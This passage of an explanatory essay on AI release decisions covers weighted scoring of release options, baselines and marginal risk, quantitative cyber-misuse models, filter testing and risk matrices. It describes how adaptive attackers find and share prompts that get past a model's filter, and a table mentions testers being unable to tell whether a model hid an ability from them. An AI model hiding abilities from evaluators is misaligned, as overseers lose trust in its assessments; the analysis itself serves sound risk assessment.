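| Vetted partners | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 + *w*/3 | 0.67 |
| Filtered public service | 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/6 − *w*/6 | 0.75 |
| Downloadable weights | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 0.50 |

The winner changes where the totals of neighbouring options are equal:

- Downloadable weights and the public service tie when 1 − *w* = 5/6 − *w*/6, which gives *w* = 1/5.
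- The public service and vetted partners tie when 5/6 − *w*/6 = 1/2 + *w*/3, which gives *w* = 2/3.
- Vetted partners and holding tie when 1/2 + *w*/3 = *w*, which gives *w* = 3/4.

Downloadable weights therefore win if *w* is below 1/5, the public service wins from there up to 2/3, vetted partners win up to 3/4, and holding wins above that. If team members favour values of *w* between 0.3 and 0.6, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because the public service wins throughout that range. A team split between 0.6 and 0.8 does need to settle it, because three different options win within that range.

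Few people have a considered opinion about *w*, but they can judge how many repairs it takes to offset one incident. One incident lowers the total by *w*/6, and 1,000 repairs raise it by (1 − *w*)/12. An incident therefore cancels out 2*w*/(1 − *w*) thousand repairs, which is 500 repairs at the first tie, 4,000 at the second and 6,000 at the third. The same figures follow from the original table. For example, moving from vetted partners to the public service adds one incident and 4,000 repairs, so anyone who thinks an incident outweighs 4,000 repairs has reason to stay with the partners.

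These results depend on the scores as well as the weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, UK government guidance updated in 2024, gives an example in which Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight on C's best criterion rises from 50% to 60%, and two other weights fall, C leads by 83 to 82.5. But the guidance gives C a score of 40 on one criterion in an early table and 80 in the later ones, apparently because of a small copying error. With a score of 40, Option A would have won under both sets of weights, so the error affects the result more than the change in weights does.

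The simple sum also makes two assumptions that a release team should check. The first is that the criteria are independent, but repairs can prevent incidents because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed. The team has to decide whether its incident estimates already include this protection, or it may count the effect twice or miss it. The second is that the sixth incident is as bad as the first, and the last thousand repairs are as valuable as the first thousand.

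That second assumption can eliminate a reasonable compromise. Suppose the developer adds a public service with lighter filters, which would lead to four incidents and 10,500 repairs. No other option dominates it. Compared with the stricter service, it adds two incidents and only 500 repairs, or 250 repairs per additional incident. Releasing downloadable weights would add another two incidents and 1,500 repairs, or 750 per additional incident. Anyone who accepts the first exchange should accept the second, so the lighter filter is never the best choice, whatever weight the team gives incidents. It could be the best choice if the fifth and sixth incidents were much worse than the earlier ones, perhaps because they would overwhelm the people who respond to attacks. The team would need a curved scale for incidents instead of a straight one to represent that.

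### How removing a losing option changes the winner

Now suppose the developer rules out downloadable weights because it could never recall them. The worst remaining number of incidents is two, and the best remaining number of repairs is 10,000. If the team rescales both columns using these values and keeps *w* at 0.5, it gets a new winner, even though the removed option was tied for last place and removing it should make no difference to the others.

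| Option | Safety score | Benefit score | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Vetted partners | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Filtered public service | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The public service led with 0.75 before, and now vetted partners lead with 0.55. The estimates for both options are unchanged, but the weights mean something different. In the first table, equal weights meant that avoiding six incidents was worth as much as 12,000 repairs, or 2,000 repairs per incident. In the second, they mean that avoiding two incidents is worth as much as 10,000 repairs, or 5,000 per incident. The team has more than doubled the number of repairs it treats as equal to avoiding one incident, without discussing the change.

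To keep the old trade-off of 2,000 repairs, the team would have to lower *w* to 2/7, or about 0.29. The public service would then rank first again with a score of 0.71, ahead of vetted partners at 0.57 and holding at 0.29.

This is why analysts ask for swing weights, which measure the importance of moving from the worst to the best value of a criterion within the table. The UK guidance describes a common procedure in which participants give 100 points to the swing that matters most to them, then rate each of the others against it. In the guidance's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety but should give it little weight if all the cars on its list are about equally safe. Similarly, a release team should ask how going from two incidents to none compares with going from no repairs to 10,000, rather than how important it is to prevent misuse. It should ask again whenever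 the ends of a range change.

People are bad at making this adjustment on their own. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes an experiment by Fischer in which participants weighed a job's salary against its holidays. The holidays ranged from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in another. Doubling the range should have roughly doubled the weight on holidays, but when participants simply assigned weights, the weight on holidays did not rise. They did better, though not perfectly, when they compared the two ranges directly or adjusted one until it mattered as much as the other. Keeney has called this neglect of ranges "the most common critical mistake."

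Asking the question in more than one way helps to catch the mistake. Baron reports that people did not seriously object when researchers asked them to resolve inconsistencies in their answers about health. Keeney and Raiffa found the same with clients, who usually felt unsure about some of their answers and were willing to revise them. A release team could give its swing weights, work out how many repairs per incident they imply, and check whether its members still agree with that number.

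The team could also avoid weighting the criteria. *Even swaps*, an article by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, describes a method in which decision-makers change an option on one criterion and adjust it on another to keep it equally attractive. The release team might ask how many repairs it would give up to reduce the public service's incidents from two to one. If the answer is 2,000, the public service is as good as an option with one incident and 8,000 repairs, which dominates vetted partners with one incident and 6,000. If the answer is 5,000, vetted partners are the better option. Removing downloadable weights from the table would not change either result.

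### Limits that no benefit can buy off

In a weighted sum, enough repairs can make up for any number of incidents. Many people would accept this for small thefts but not for deaths. The usual remedy is to set a limit and remove every option that exceeds it before calculating scores. In a river-management example, *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice* excludes a plan that would triple the number of floods downstream, and another that costs more than the available funds despite its considerable environmental benefits. OpenAI's 2024 comment described a limit of this kind for AI, under which the company would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" risk unless mitigations brought the rating down to "Medium".

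If the developer of the flaw-finding model sets its limit at three incidents, it can't release downloadable weights, however many flaws they would help to fix. The limit needs some allowance for error because the estimates could be too low. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers missed, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. They found that developers often leave it out. The public service, with an estimate of two incidents, passes if the margin is half an incident (2 + 0.5 = 2.5) but fails if it is one and a half (2 + 1.5 = 3.5).

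Limits also create difficulties. An option with 2.9 incidents passes while one with 3.1 fails, even if the second would fix twice as many flaws. A limit of zero would rule out almost every option, because every release has some chance of contributing to a disaster, so the developer has to state the limit as a probability or as a required design feature. Removing options can also change the ranges in the table, so the developer has to set the swing weights after applying a limit, or risk the reversal that moved first place from the public service to the partners.

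Some risk managers allow offsets instead. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if the organisation achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The flaw-finding model might qualify because its repairs prevent break-ins, but it may protect different people from those it harms. A hospital that suffers an attack gains nothing from repairs to a bank's software. If the developer believes it owes each group some minimum protection, it needs to limit the harm to each group as well as reduce the total.

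A more basic objection is that harms as different as deaths and a gradual loss of public trust have no common scale. *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice* reports that some people consider it unethical to put a monetary value on environmental or social outcomes. Gregory and colleagues have met participants who take the word "trade-off" to mean that someone is about to take away something they value.

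Decision analysts can reply that every choice implies an exchange rate. A developer that chooses the public service over vetted partners has accepted one more incident in return for 4,000 more repairs, whether or not it wrote this down. This is true, but the choice doesn't show the smallest number of repairs the developer would accept for an incident, or that it was thinking in such terms at all. People who reject a common scale can still use most of the method. They can remove dominated options, apply their limits, keep the remaining columns separate, and require whoever makes the decision to explain it in words. This avoids a false impression of precision, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer treats similar releases alike.

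### What counts as zero

The four-option table shows zero incidents and zero repairs for holding the model back. Those zeros depend on the baseline, which is the state of the world the developer compares each option with. Conservation planners include "do nothing" in their tables for comparison, and that option has consequences too. In the river example, flooding gets 5% worse if nobody acts. An AI developer can choose from at least three baselines.

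One possible baseline is a world without the new model or anything like it. The four-option table uses this baseline. Comparing options against it shows the full effect of the technology, but the baseline becomes less realistic as similar models appear.

Another baseline is the developer's previous model. If that model stays in service whatever happens, and causes one incident and 3,000 repairs a year, the team can add those figures to every row or leave them out without changing the ranking of the options or the differences between them. The choice does affect whether an option meets a limit. A limit of three incidents in total leaves room for only two more, while a limit of three *added* incidents allows three more. Comparing each model only with its predecessor also allows risk to build up. If each release may be at most 10% riskier than the last, ten releases in a row can each pass the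 test while the risk grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

The third baseline is a world in which rivals' models are available, and using it can completely change the result. Suppose five developers have equivalent models. Releasing any one of them would enable 10 incidents a year, and attackers would gain nothing from having more than one.

| Models available | Incidents a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
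| Any one | 10 |
| Any four | 10 |
| All five | 10 |

Each of the five developers can truthfully say that there would be 10 incidents with or without its model, so its model adds none given that the others are released. These five contributions add up to zero, yet the five models together account for all 10 incidents. Even the developer that released first can make this argument once the others have released theirs.

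If only one of the five developers withdraws its model, the number of incidents stays the same, but if all five do, it falls by 10. Zero is therefore the right estimate of one model's effect for a developer that cannot influence its rivals, but not for a regulator that can set rules for all five or for developers that could agree among themselves. One way to divide responsibility is to consider every possible order of release and attribute all 10 incidents to whichever model comes first. Each model comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each developer's average share is two incidents. This is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory. It divides blame fairly under these assumptions, but does not predict what would happen if one developer withdrew.

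The figure of zero also depends on the rivals releasing their models. If a developer moves first and the others follow six months later, it adds half a year of incidents, or five. A developer that doesn't know what its four rivals will do might give each a 50% chance of releasing, independently of the others. The chance that none releases is then 1/16, and the developer's expected contribution is about 0.6 incidents a year. If each rival has only a 20% chance, the expected contribution is about 4.1. Independence is a generous assumption, because the first release makes it easier for the other developers to argue that theirs add nothing.

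The same baseline has to apply to benefits. If the five models would find the same flaws, each adds zero repairs as well as zero incidents. A developer that excludes harms its rivals' models would cause anyway, but counts all the repairs as its own, would make nearly any release look good.

### The marginal-risk argument and the replies to it

Marginal risk is the risk that an option adds to the risk that would exist without it. The idea became prominent in the 2024 debate over whether developers should release model weights. Kapoor and colleagues argued that many warnings about open models had not compared their risks with those of existing technology. For example, researchers had shown that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies at the time found that language models did not significantly improve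 access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

The six steps proposed by Kapoor and colleagues begin with identifying a specific threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The fourth step is to present evidence of added risk, and the fifth is to ask how easily society could defend against it. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that the gaps did not make those studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk to society.

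The method did not always favour openness. The authors found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person and run them on an ordinary laptop. They did not assume that hosted models were safe either, since users could sometimes get around the safeguards. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could also use the new models.

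The argument influenced policy. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, urged the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to consider marginal risk in its review of open weights. NTIA's report then defined both marginal risks and marginal benefits as those that open weights add beyond those of closed models or other technologies, so it measured both against the same baseline. Some developers now have marginal-risk rules in their safety policies.

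The five-model case is probably the most damaging reply. A rule that allows any release with a low marginal risk could allow all five models, one after another, even though a joint decision would have stopped them. Defenders of the argument can answer that a single developer can't make a joint decision, and that holding back alone would lose benefits without improving safety. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether rules, agreements and a developer's example could still influence rivals' releases. Kapoor and colleagues recognised that developers might need to coordinate their releases, and that the Kapoor framework would not make them do so.

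Risk estimates can also go out of date. The low rating for flaw-finding depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By 2026 Anthropic was reserving the less restricted version of its top model for vetted users, including cyberdefenders, which suggests that it no longer took that balance for granted. An estimate for downloadable weights has to hold for as long as copies exist, and it has to cover modified versions too. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI recommended that developers test the ways a malicious user could plausibly alter an open model, including by further training.

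OpenAI also expected that today's most advanced capabilities would eventually spread widely whatever any one developer did. This seems to support the marginal-risk argument, but it is also a reason to delay release. OpenAI suggested that a developer with a dangerous model could give operators of critical infrastructure time to prepare by warning them or limiting access for a while. Holding back the flaw-finding model for six months might not prevent a rival's release, but maintainers would have time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find first.

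Missing evidence is another difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. That is a fair summary of what researchers knew in 2024, but "no evidence of added risk" is a weaker finding than "evidence of little added risk", and a developer in a hurry can easily confuse the two. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out risks nobody has thought of, and they chose not to consider scenarios in which AI systems take control from people.

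A large baseline may also distort people's judgement. Baron found that people were less willing to pay for a programme that cured a fixed number of patients when a larger number would remain uncured. Decision-makers may likewise give too little weight to five extra incidents when 500 already occur, although the five extra victims are harmed just as much as they would be if there were no others.

None of these replies justifies ignoring the baseline. Without one, a developer would blame its model for phishing emails that people already send and spam filters already catch. It is better to show results against more than one baseline. If a rival has already published equivalent weights, the row for downloadable weights could list six added incidents a year compared with a world without such models, and none compared with the current world. A regulator setting a rule for the whole industry would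 need the first figure, and a developer deciding alone would need the second.

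## Likelihoods, ranges and the faults of risk matrices

The four-option example used invented incident counts. A developer comparing real options has to estimate them, often for attacks that nobody has yet carried out with the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks each risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. Assessors choose a scenario with a specific attacker, target and type of attack. They estimate how often such attacks start, how likely the attacker is to complete every step, and how much damage a successful attack causes. They do this first for a world without AI, then for one where attackers have a model with particular abilities. Multiplying the three estimates gives the expected harm in each world, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

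### From a scenario to a figure

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its worked example is a gang of about ten people that attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through unpatched software, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

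To estimate how many such gangs exist, the team started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who rent their tools from a larger operation. It assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size and that 40% of those, or 80, attacked businesses of this kind. It assumed that 40% of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through unpatched software. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

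Criminals don't publish their failed attempts, so the total number was harder to estimate. Three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for each gang, and the team settled on 200.

The chance of success comes from a chain of steps based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The gang has to gain higher privileges on the network (70%), move to other machines (65%), collect sensitive data (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%) and encrypt the files (80%). All five would succeed about 29% of the time. Four other steps, such as getting in and sending out the data, bring the overall chance down to 6.4%.

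A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is an average that includes the 70% or so of victims who don't pay. The expected harm without AI is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the team extended the ransom part of the model to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Reported ransom payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024. The figures are reasonably close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model.

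Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, which is how the team asked experts to estimate them. Alternative routes need a different formula. If an attacker can try both a phishing email that works 30% of the time and a software flaw that works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. This kind of model leaves out routes that nobody thought of, so it tends to underestimate the chance of success.

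### Estimating what AI changes

Nobody has records showing how a given AI model changes the number of ransomware gangs, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to base their estimates on benchmark tasks. For each task, the experts imagined an AI that could reliably solve that task but nothing harder, then estimated each part of the scenario for criminals using that AI. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

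The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks for each benchmark, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

Some of the answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Experts who disagreed with the group did not always give wider ranges, which suggests that some were overconfident.

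This process was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

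The best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. These experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so the falls may be due more to the method than to AI's effect on the attacks.

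The ranges for the ransomware scenario are very wide, even though these come from the less uncertain simulated experts.

| Factor | Best estimate without AI | 90% range with the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
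| Total harm each year | $102 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total harm is about 200 times the bottom. Even this range may be too narrow, because the experts estimated averages, and a few extreme attacks could account for much of the damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack AI helps with most.

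### Adding the effect of safeguards

The nine models assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, because determined people could usually get around the safeguards of the time. This assumption is fair for downloadable weights. For a hosted service, the developer also needs to include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted help despite the safeguards, which Murray and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

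Suppose a new model would add $50 million a year to the $102 million of harm that ransomware gangs cause without it. The percentages here are also invented.

| Option | Chance of unrestricted help | Added harm each year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | 2% | $1 million |
| Filtered public service | 30% | $15 million |
| Downloadable weights | 100% | $50 million |

The percentage applies only to the $50 million that the model adds. If the developer multiplied the whole $152 million by 30%, it would get $46 million for the public service, which is less than the harm without AI. That calculation would wrongly assume that the filter also stops attacks that never involved the model.

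A developer can't take the benefits column from the same source. The nine models leave out any new defences that AI makes possible, so they would miss the attacks that a flaw-finding model prevents.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Developers can at least test their safeguards. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a filtered model, and every attempt fails. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. When every attempt fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 attempts without a success, and 0.01% requires about 30,000.

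For a large service, 1% is not very reassuring. If people make a million attempts a year, the test is consistent with as many as 10,000 successes.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 prompts are rewordings of ten ideas, and rewording rarely changes the result, the testers have effectively made about ten attempts. The upper limit is then about 26%.

Real attackers create a bigger problem because they adapt. Suppose one in 10,000 possible prompts gets past the filter. A test of 300 random prompts would miss the weakness 97% of the time, but an attacker whose software tries 50,000 prompts would almost certainly find it. The attacker could then reuse the working prompt and share it with others, whose success rate would be close to 100% until the developer fixed the fault. The test result of "below 1%" would be correct for random prompts but would not predict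 how often these people succeed.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes this as a gap between what evaluations measure and what risk models need. Most evaluations use controlled, simplified conditions so that results are easy to reproduce and compare. A more useful test for risk modeling might give skilled attackers several weeks and record how long they take to find a method that works repeatedly. The developer could then estimate how many real attackers would spend that much effort, and how quickly it would notice them.

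### Ranking options whose ranges overlap

Comparing options can still be useful with ranges this wide, because much of the uncertainty affects all of them in the same way. For example, if the developer doesn't know how many criminals will want to misuse the model, it may be underestimating the incidents for every option.

Suppose that releasing a model to vetted partners would lead to *k* incidents a year and releasing it as a public service would lead to 2*k*, where *k* is unknown but between 0.25 and 4.

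| Value of *k* | Vetted partners | Public service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The ranges for partners (0.25 to 4) and the public service (0.5 to 8) overlap heavily, but partners always have fewer incidents because both options depend on the same *k*. Someone who saw only the ranges might wrongly conclude that the developer couldn't tell which option was safer.

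If each option instead had its own unknown factor, and both factors ranged independently from 0.25 to 4 with every doubling equally likely, the partner programme would have more incidents than the public service about 28% of the time. Real options fall between these two cases. Criminal demand affects both, but a weak filter affects only the public service, and a careless partner affects only the partner programme. Assessors therefore have to work out which doubts the options share before they can say how certain the ranking is.

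Simulation can handle this if the assessors calculate every option with the same random values for the shared factors. Murray and colleagues do something similar within each scenario, where each simulated result uses only one expert's estimates. If an expert is pessimistic about several factors, the simulation uses those pessimistic estimates together.

Developers should report each option's level of risk as well as the differences between options. The differences show which option is safer and by how much, but developers also need the levels to judge whether an option is safe enough. If the limit is three incidents, the partner option exceeds it when *k* is above 3, and the public service exceeds it when *k* is above 1.5.

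Knowing for certain how the options rank on safety may not be enough to choose between them. In the four-option example, moving from partners to the public service allowed 4,000 more repairs. If *k* is 0.25, the developer gains 16,000 repairs for each added incident, but if *k* is 4, it gains only 1,000. A developer that wants at least 2,000 repairs for each added incident should choose the public service only if *k* is 2 or less.

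Risk models can agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the amount of harm. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models have different origins, because two models that rely on the same simulated experts might agree only because they share a mistake.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

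Many teams avoid numbers like these and use a risk matrix, such as the Codex index. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical critique of these matrices. Eight to Late (2009), a project management blog, explains it for general readers. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

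For example, a five-by-five grid might divide likelihood (0 to 1) and severity (0 to 100) into five equal bands each. A risk's score is its likelihood band number multiplied by its severity band number.

| Hazard | Likelihood (band) | Severity (band) | Score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 (1) | 99 (5) | 5 | 18.8 |
| B | 0.41 (3) | 21 (2) | 6 | 8.6 |

Hazard B gets the higher score, although hazard A has more than twice the expected harm. Hazard A is near the top of both its bands and hazard B is near the bottom of both its bands, so rounding understates A's risk and overstates B's.

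The grid can also give very different risks the same score, a fault critics call range compression. A hazard with likelihood 0.01 and severity 1 scores 1, and so does one with likelihood 0.19 and severity 19, though the second hazard's expected harm is about 360 times as great.

Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. For example, a two-by-two grid might have scales that run from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and be used to rate hazards whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated "medium", but its expected harm is only 0.065. One with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is rated "low", but its expected harm is 0.14. Among these hazards, every "low" one has more expected harm than every "medium" one. This matters for AI because developers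 often have to compare frequent small errors with rare disasters.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked at how engineers use these grids in practice. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, they searched for papers on risk matrices, removed older papers and repeated examples, and examined 30 that recommended matrices and showed one in use. They discuss known problems, including range compression and people's tendency to avoid the highest and lowest categories, and identify three new ones.

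One new problem is that the ranking can depend on which end of the scale gets the number 1. In the example above, 5 is the worst band. If the team makes 1 the worst band instead, hazard A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and hazard B scores 3 × 4 = 12. Lower scores now mean greater risk, so the ranking reverses and hazard A ranks as the greater risk, even though the hazards are the same.

Thirty petroleum papers can't show how often AI developers make such mistakes. The arithmetic is the same in any industry, however.

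### Design rules and the case for screening

Cox proposed minimum rules for colour-coded risk matrices. The most basic is that every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green cell, so a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Expected harm changes along the edge, so a point just on the green side where it is high would be worse than a point just on the red side where it is low. The Codex grid passes this test, since none of its "unacceptable" cells touches an "acceptable" one.

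Cox's other rules require an intermediate colour between green and red, and similar colours for similar risks. Together, the rules force the entire lowest likelihood column and lowest severity row to be green. On the five-by-five grid, a 19% chance of almost the worst possible harm would therefore get the lowest rating. This happens because the bottom likelihood band is wide enough to include both 19% and one in a million.

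*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Talbot, a risk practitioner, is more sympathetic to matrices but agrees with Cox that people should use them cautiously and explain the judgements behind them. Talbot also points out that Cox's article contains only one table defining severity levels, which is a poor example, and lacks proper descriptions of the likelihood levels. Better definitions would help people apply the categories consistently, but would not correct the errors in the scores of hazards A and B, which occur even when everyone knows the exact numbers.

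A matrix is easiest to defend as a screening tool that sorts a long list of hazards into those that need careful analysis and those that probably don't. Wider bands at the high end make it better at this. Suppose each band covers values ten times as large as the one before, and the team adds the band numbers instead of multiplying them. Hazards A and B then fall in the same cell, so the grid fails to separate them but no longer puts them in the wrong order. The order can still be wrong when two totals differ by one, but when they differ by two or more, the hazard with the higher total always has the greater expected harm.

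Some proposals for AI use such bands. Murray and colleagues describe one by Wisakanto and colleagues that has ten risk levels and covers harms from marginal to globally catastrophic. A grid like this could help a team decide which hazards to model in detail, but it would be a poor way to choose between a partner programme and a public service, whose risks may differ by a factor of only two or three.

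Teams still need judgement when they replace the matrix with numbers. A team that reports $102 million without the range may mislead its readers more than one that reports "high". For a quick decision about a minor hazard, a rough category may be all that the evidence supports.

### Adding up risks and safeguards

A release option usually has many hazards, and decision-makers want to know the total risk. Matrix ratings can't provide it, because nobody can say how many "low" risks equal a "medium" one. Teams can also lower the ratings by splitting one hazard into several. On the five-by-five grid, a hazard with likelihood 0.3 and severity 90 scores 10. If the team divides it into three hazards with likelihood 0.1 and the same severity, each scores only 5, and the table looks safer.

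Expected harms can be added, even when the hazards are related, as long as no two rows count the same damage. This condition is easy to break. One of the nine cyber models covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs, and includes the damage those gangs cause. A developer that added it to a general row for ransomware would count some of the attacks twice. The nine scenarios also leave gaps, so Murray and colleagues warn that the change in total cyber risk is hard to estimate from their models.

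The total expected harm doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Suppose an option has ten hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing $10 million in damage this year. The expected total is $5 million. If the hazards are independent, the chance of losing at least $50 million is about one in 16,000. If all ten have the same cause, such as the theft of the model's weights, the chance of losing $100 million is 5%. A table with ten rows looks the same in both cases, so it should show which hazards share a cause.

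Safeguards can fail on the same requests. Suppose a developer has two filters, and each blocks 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both. But the filters may have learned from the same examples, or both may be weak in the same language. If the second filter catches only half of the requests that beat the first, 5% get through. If it catches none of them, 10% get through. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, 100, 500 or 1,000 would get through in the three cases.

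To find out which case applies, the developer should test the second filter on requests that got past the first. The multiplication should use the success rate from that test, not the filter's success rate on ordinary dangerous requests.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that risk factors are independent, which they consider rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every connection between factors quickly becomes impractical, since five factors have ten possible pairs and ten have 45. Murray and colleagues suggest adding shared causes to the model directly. For safeguards, the developer could identify a single event that would defeat several of them and estimate its likelihood.

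### What the EU's code accepts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has rules on risk estimates and safety margins for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission starts enforcement.

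Measure 3.4 of the code, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They can express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. It can be qualitative, quantitative or semi-quantitative (numbers assigned to verbal categories). A single word such as "moderate" or a grid of the kind Cox criticised can therefore be enough.

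The measure also requires developers to use methods that are at least state of the art. This could eventually rule out the weakest matrices, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. For now, two developers can follow the same measure and publish estimates that cannot be compared with each other.

Measure 4.1 of the code requires an appropriate safety margin but doesn't set its size. When choosing the margin, developers can consider, among other factors, how accurate similar assessments have been.

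A developer could base the margin on the range of its estimate. In the example with the unknown factor *k*, suppose the limit is three incidents and every doubling of *k* is equally likely. To be 80% sure of staying within the limit, the developer should compare it with the 80th percentile of each option's range. That is 2.3 incidents for partners, which is within the limit, and 4.6 for the public service, which exceeds it. To be 90% sure, the developer would have to rule out the partner option too, because its 90th percentile is just over three.

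Choosing between 80% and 90% confidence is a judgement about how much risk to accept, so the developer should make it before seeing which options pass. A percentile also reflects only the uncertainties included in the range. If the range leaves out the possibility that a new kind of attack would defeat every filter, requiring 99% confidence would not account for it.

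## Recording uncertainty that has no number

A developer that can't express a doubt as a numerical range still has to record it somewhere. If it leaves the cell blank, busy readers will tend to assume there is nothing to worry about, although only one of the four common explanations for a blank cell is reassuring.

### What a blank cell can mean

| Explanation | Example from an AI release | What to write in the cell |
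|---|---|---|
| Not assessed | Nobody tested the filter in Swahili | "Not assessed", with a name and a date for doing it |
| Assessed, but not quantifiable | Testers can't tell whether the model hid an ability from them | What they tried, why it gave no number, and what they assume |
| Judged negligible | Wrong answers about celebrities' love lives do too little harm to rate | The judgement and the evidence for it |
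| Withheld | The developer knows a prompt that beats the filter | That something is missing, why, and who has seen it |

According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, so gaps in assessment are probably common. Tests without a usable result in numbers also affect releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding is compatible with either a 1% or a 60% probability that the models would do so.

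Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since publishing a prompt that gets past a filter would help attackers. But the missing details can affect the verdict. In 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, and the public version of that review leaves out examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

A hazard that nobody has listed has no row in a release table. The table can therefore include a final row for unlisted hazards, which describes how the team searched for hazards and what it could still undo if it missed one. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter, describes a related case in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change knew about a hazard but did not assess it. The panel's fourth report left out the rapid flow of polar ice sheets but noted the exclusion, so someone planning a sea wall could at least see that the projections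 were incomplete.

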